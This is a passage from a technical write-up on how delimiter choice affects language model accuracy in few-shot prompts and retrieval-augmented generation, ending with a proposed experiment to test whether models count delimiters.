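The other remedy was to fine-tune a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, on conversations with randomly varying delimiters. Su and colleagues report that this didn't help, but their results show that the model had hardly any sensitivity to remove after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Its MMLU scores with the 30 delimiters all fell between 57.0% and 58.1%. With random delimiters in training, the scores were about 2 points lower and slightly more spread out.

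This is surprising because the 3B model also did much better than the 8B model's average of 39.8%. It suggests that the wide ranges depend partly on how particular instruction-tuned models respond to examples inside a chat message, and are not an inevitable result of how transformers process delimiters.

The models in the table all date from 2024, so current models may have very different ranges. A slightly newer model, Gemma 3 4B, may be less sensitive. When Bai and colleagues hid the template tokens from it, it still averaged 81.4% on three datasets, compared with 85.6% when they hid the content. On AGNews it scored 76.8% without the template tokens, compared with 0.9% for Llama 2 7B. However, hiding tokens is a different edit from those in the table, and one small model can't establish a trend.

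### Delimiters in retrieved text

Delimiters also affect retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers a question from documents that a search system adds to the prompt. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified version of this task in *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using random identifiers as keys and values. A standard identifier has 32 characters in five groups separated by hyphens. Replacing the hyphens with "&" reduced the accuracy of Llama 2 7B Chat from 0.810 to 0.102, averaged over different positions of the correct key.

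These delimiters divide a single identifier into groups rather than separating entries, so the result shows how sensitive models can be to punctuation but is only loosely related to separating demonstrations. The Llama models did best without hyphens. Qwen2.5 1.5B did better with hyphens when the prompt contained 40 short entries, but better without them when it contained ten longer ones (0.949 against 0.854).

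Chen and colleagues found that, in Qwen2.5 1.5B, changing the delimiter also changes how many tokens the text contains, and versions with more tokens had lower accuracy (r = −0.82). This confound applies to any experiment of this kind. If all 40 keys and all 40 values are standard identifiers, the prompt contains 320 hyphens, and a replacement that needs one extra token each time adds 320 tokens. An edit that seems to change only the type of delimiter can therefore push the entries much further apart.

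Token count can't explain the results for Llama 2, because its tokenizer gives many of these symbols one token each and its accuracy still changed with the delimiter. Chen and colleagues also tested whether token frequency in the fine-tuning data affected the accuracy of Alpaca 7B. They replaced tokens in the text with very common or very rare ones and found no clear relationship. This is weak evidence that familiarity doesn't matter, because they replaced tokens in the text rather than the delimiters and didn't account for the much larger pre-training data.

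Their remedy chooses a delimiter for each model by looking at attention. If μ is the average position that the final token attends to in the last layer, on a scale from 0 at the start of the prompt to 1 at the end, each candidate gets the score

$$1 - 2\,|\mu - 0.5|$$

The score is highest when attention is centred on the middle of the prompt. It is a crude measure of balance, because a model that splits its attention evenly between the first and last tokens also has μ = 0.5 and gets a perfect score. Chen and colleagues want to avoid attention to only the two ends.

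The method then replaces the spaces in half of the retrieved documents' sentences with the chosen delimiter. On questions with one relevant document among ten, this raised accuracy for all four models, by nearly 30% for Llama 2 7B. On LongBench v2, a more realistic benchmark with 503 questions, overall accuracy rose by at most 1 percentage point, or about five questions.

Replacing spaces adds many delimiters inside each document, so a count of all preceding delimiters would no longer match the number of documents. If the models relied on that count to keep documents apart, performance should drop. Even the small gains therefore suggest that the models don't rely on it for this task, or that their heads don't treat a hyphen or full stop between words as a boundary.

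### Adding delimiters between sentences

Adding a delimiter at real boundaries is a more natural edit. The delimiters added in *Think in Sentences* and *SepSeq* both drew more attention than the ordinary ones. The *Think in Sentences* result is hard to apply to ordinary models, because fine-tuning can teach a model to use the new delimiter in ways it never used newlines. *SepSeq* involved no training, so it avoids this problem.

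Both results show that models attend to a clear boundary mark, and better performance would show that the mark is useful. Neither finding would require the model to count separators. It could use a separator as a place to store a summary of the sentence, a fixed point for measuring distance, or a sign that one unit has ended.

### An edit that could test counting

Editing prompts is a poor way to test whether a model counts delimiters, because accuracy and the number of delimiters can change independently. Swapping the field names lowers accuracy without changing the number of delimiters, while removing the newlines from the SST-2 template reduces the number but leaves accuracy about the same. A model that counts well might also handle an extra delimiter, since the later segments would still have different numbers from one another.

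The table experiment on Qwen3-4B is better designed because it controls for distance by comparing extra bars with random characters. But finding a cell in a table requires the column's position, so a wrong count leads directly to a wrong answer, whereas the correct label in sentiment classification doesn't depend on whether the test query is the third or fourth segment.

A useful edit for few-shot prompts would therefore leave the demonstrations alone and measure the model's internal vectors as well as its accuracy. One way to do this is to add a short preamble to the film review prompt:

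| Preamble | Familiar delimiters added | Tokens added |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary words | 0 | 10 |
| Seven words, two colons and a newline | 3 | 10 |
| Seven words and three unfamiliar symbols | 0 | 10 |
| Seventeen words, two colons and a newline | 3 | 20 |

The second preamble adds as many delimiters as a complete demonstration does. Comparing it with the first shows the effect of the number of delimiters, because every later token has the same position in both prompts. Comparing it with the third shows whether the delimiters have to be familiar, and comparing it with the fourth shows the effect of spacing. The words should separate the delimiters so that they don't merge into one token, and several sets of words would be needed to average out the effects of their meaning.

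If early layers count delimiters, the second and fourth preambles should shift the vectors of all later words similarly, compared with delimiter-free preambles of the same length. The third preamble should do so only if the heads also count unfamiliar symbols. Accuracy might hardly change in any of these conditions, so a purely behavioural test could miss counting that does occur.

The next step is to test whether later layers use the shift. The second preamble raises the second review's delimiter count from four to seven, which is the count for the test query's text in the original prompt. Researchers could measure how the vectors of the review's words in an early layer differ between the first and second preambles, then add that difference to the same words' vectors in the original prompt. The second review would then appear to have the same count as the test query, with its words and position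 unchanged.

If later layers separate segments by this count, the final colon should attend more to the second review, and its summary of the test query should mix the two texts. Adding the shift caused by the unfamiliar symbols, or a random change of the same size, should have less effect. If the final colon still does not attend to the second review, the model either separates the segments in another way or has other information that makes up for a wrong count.
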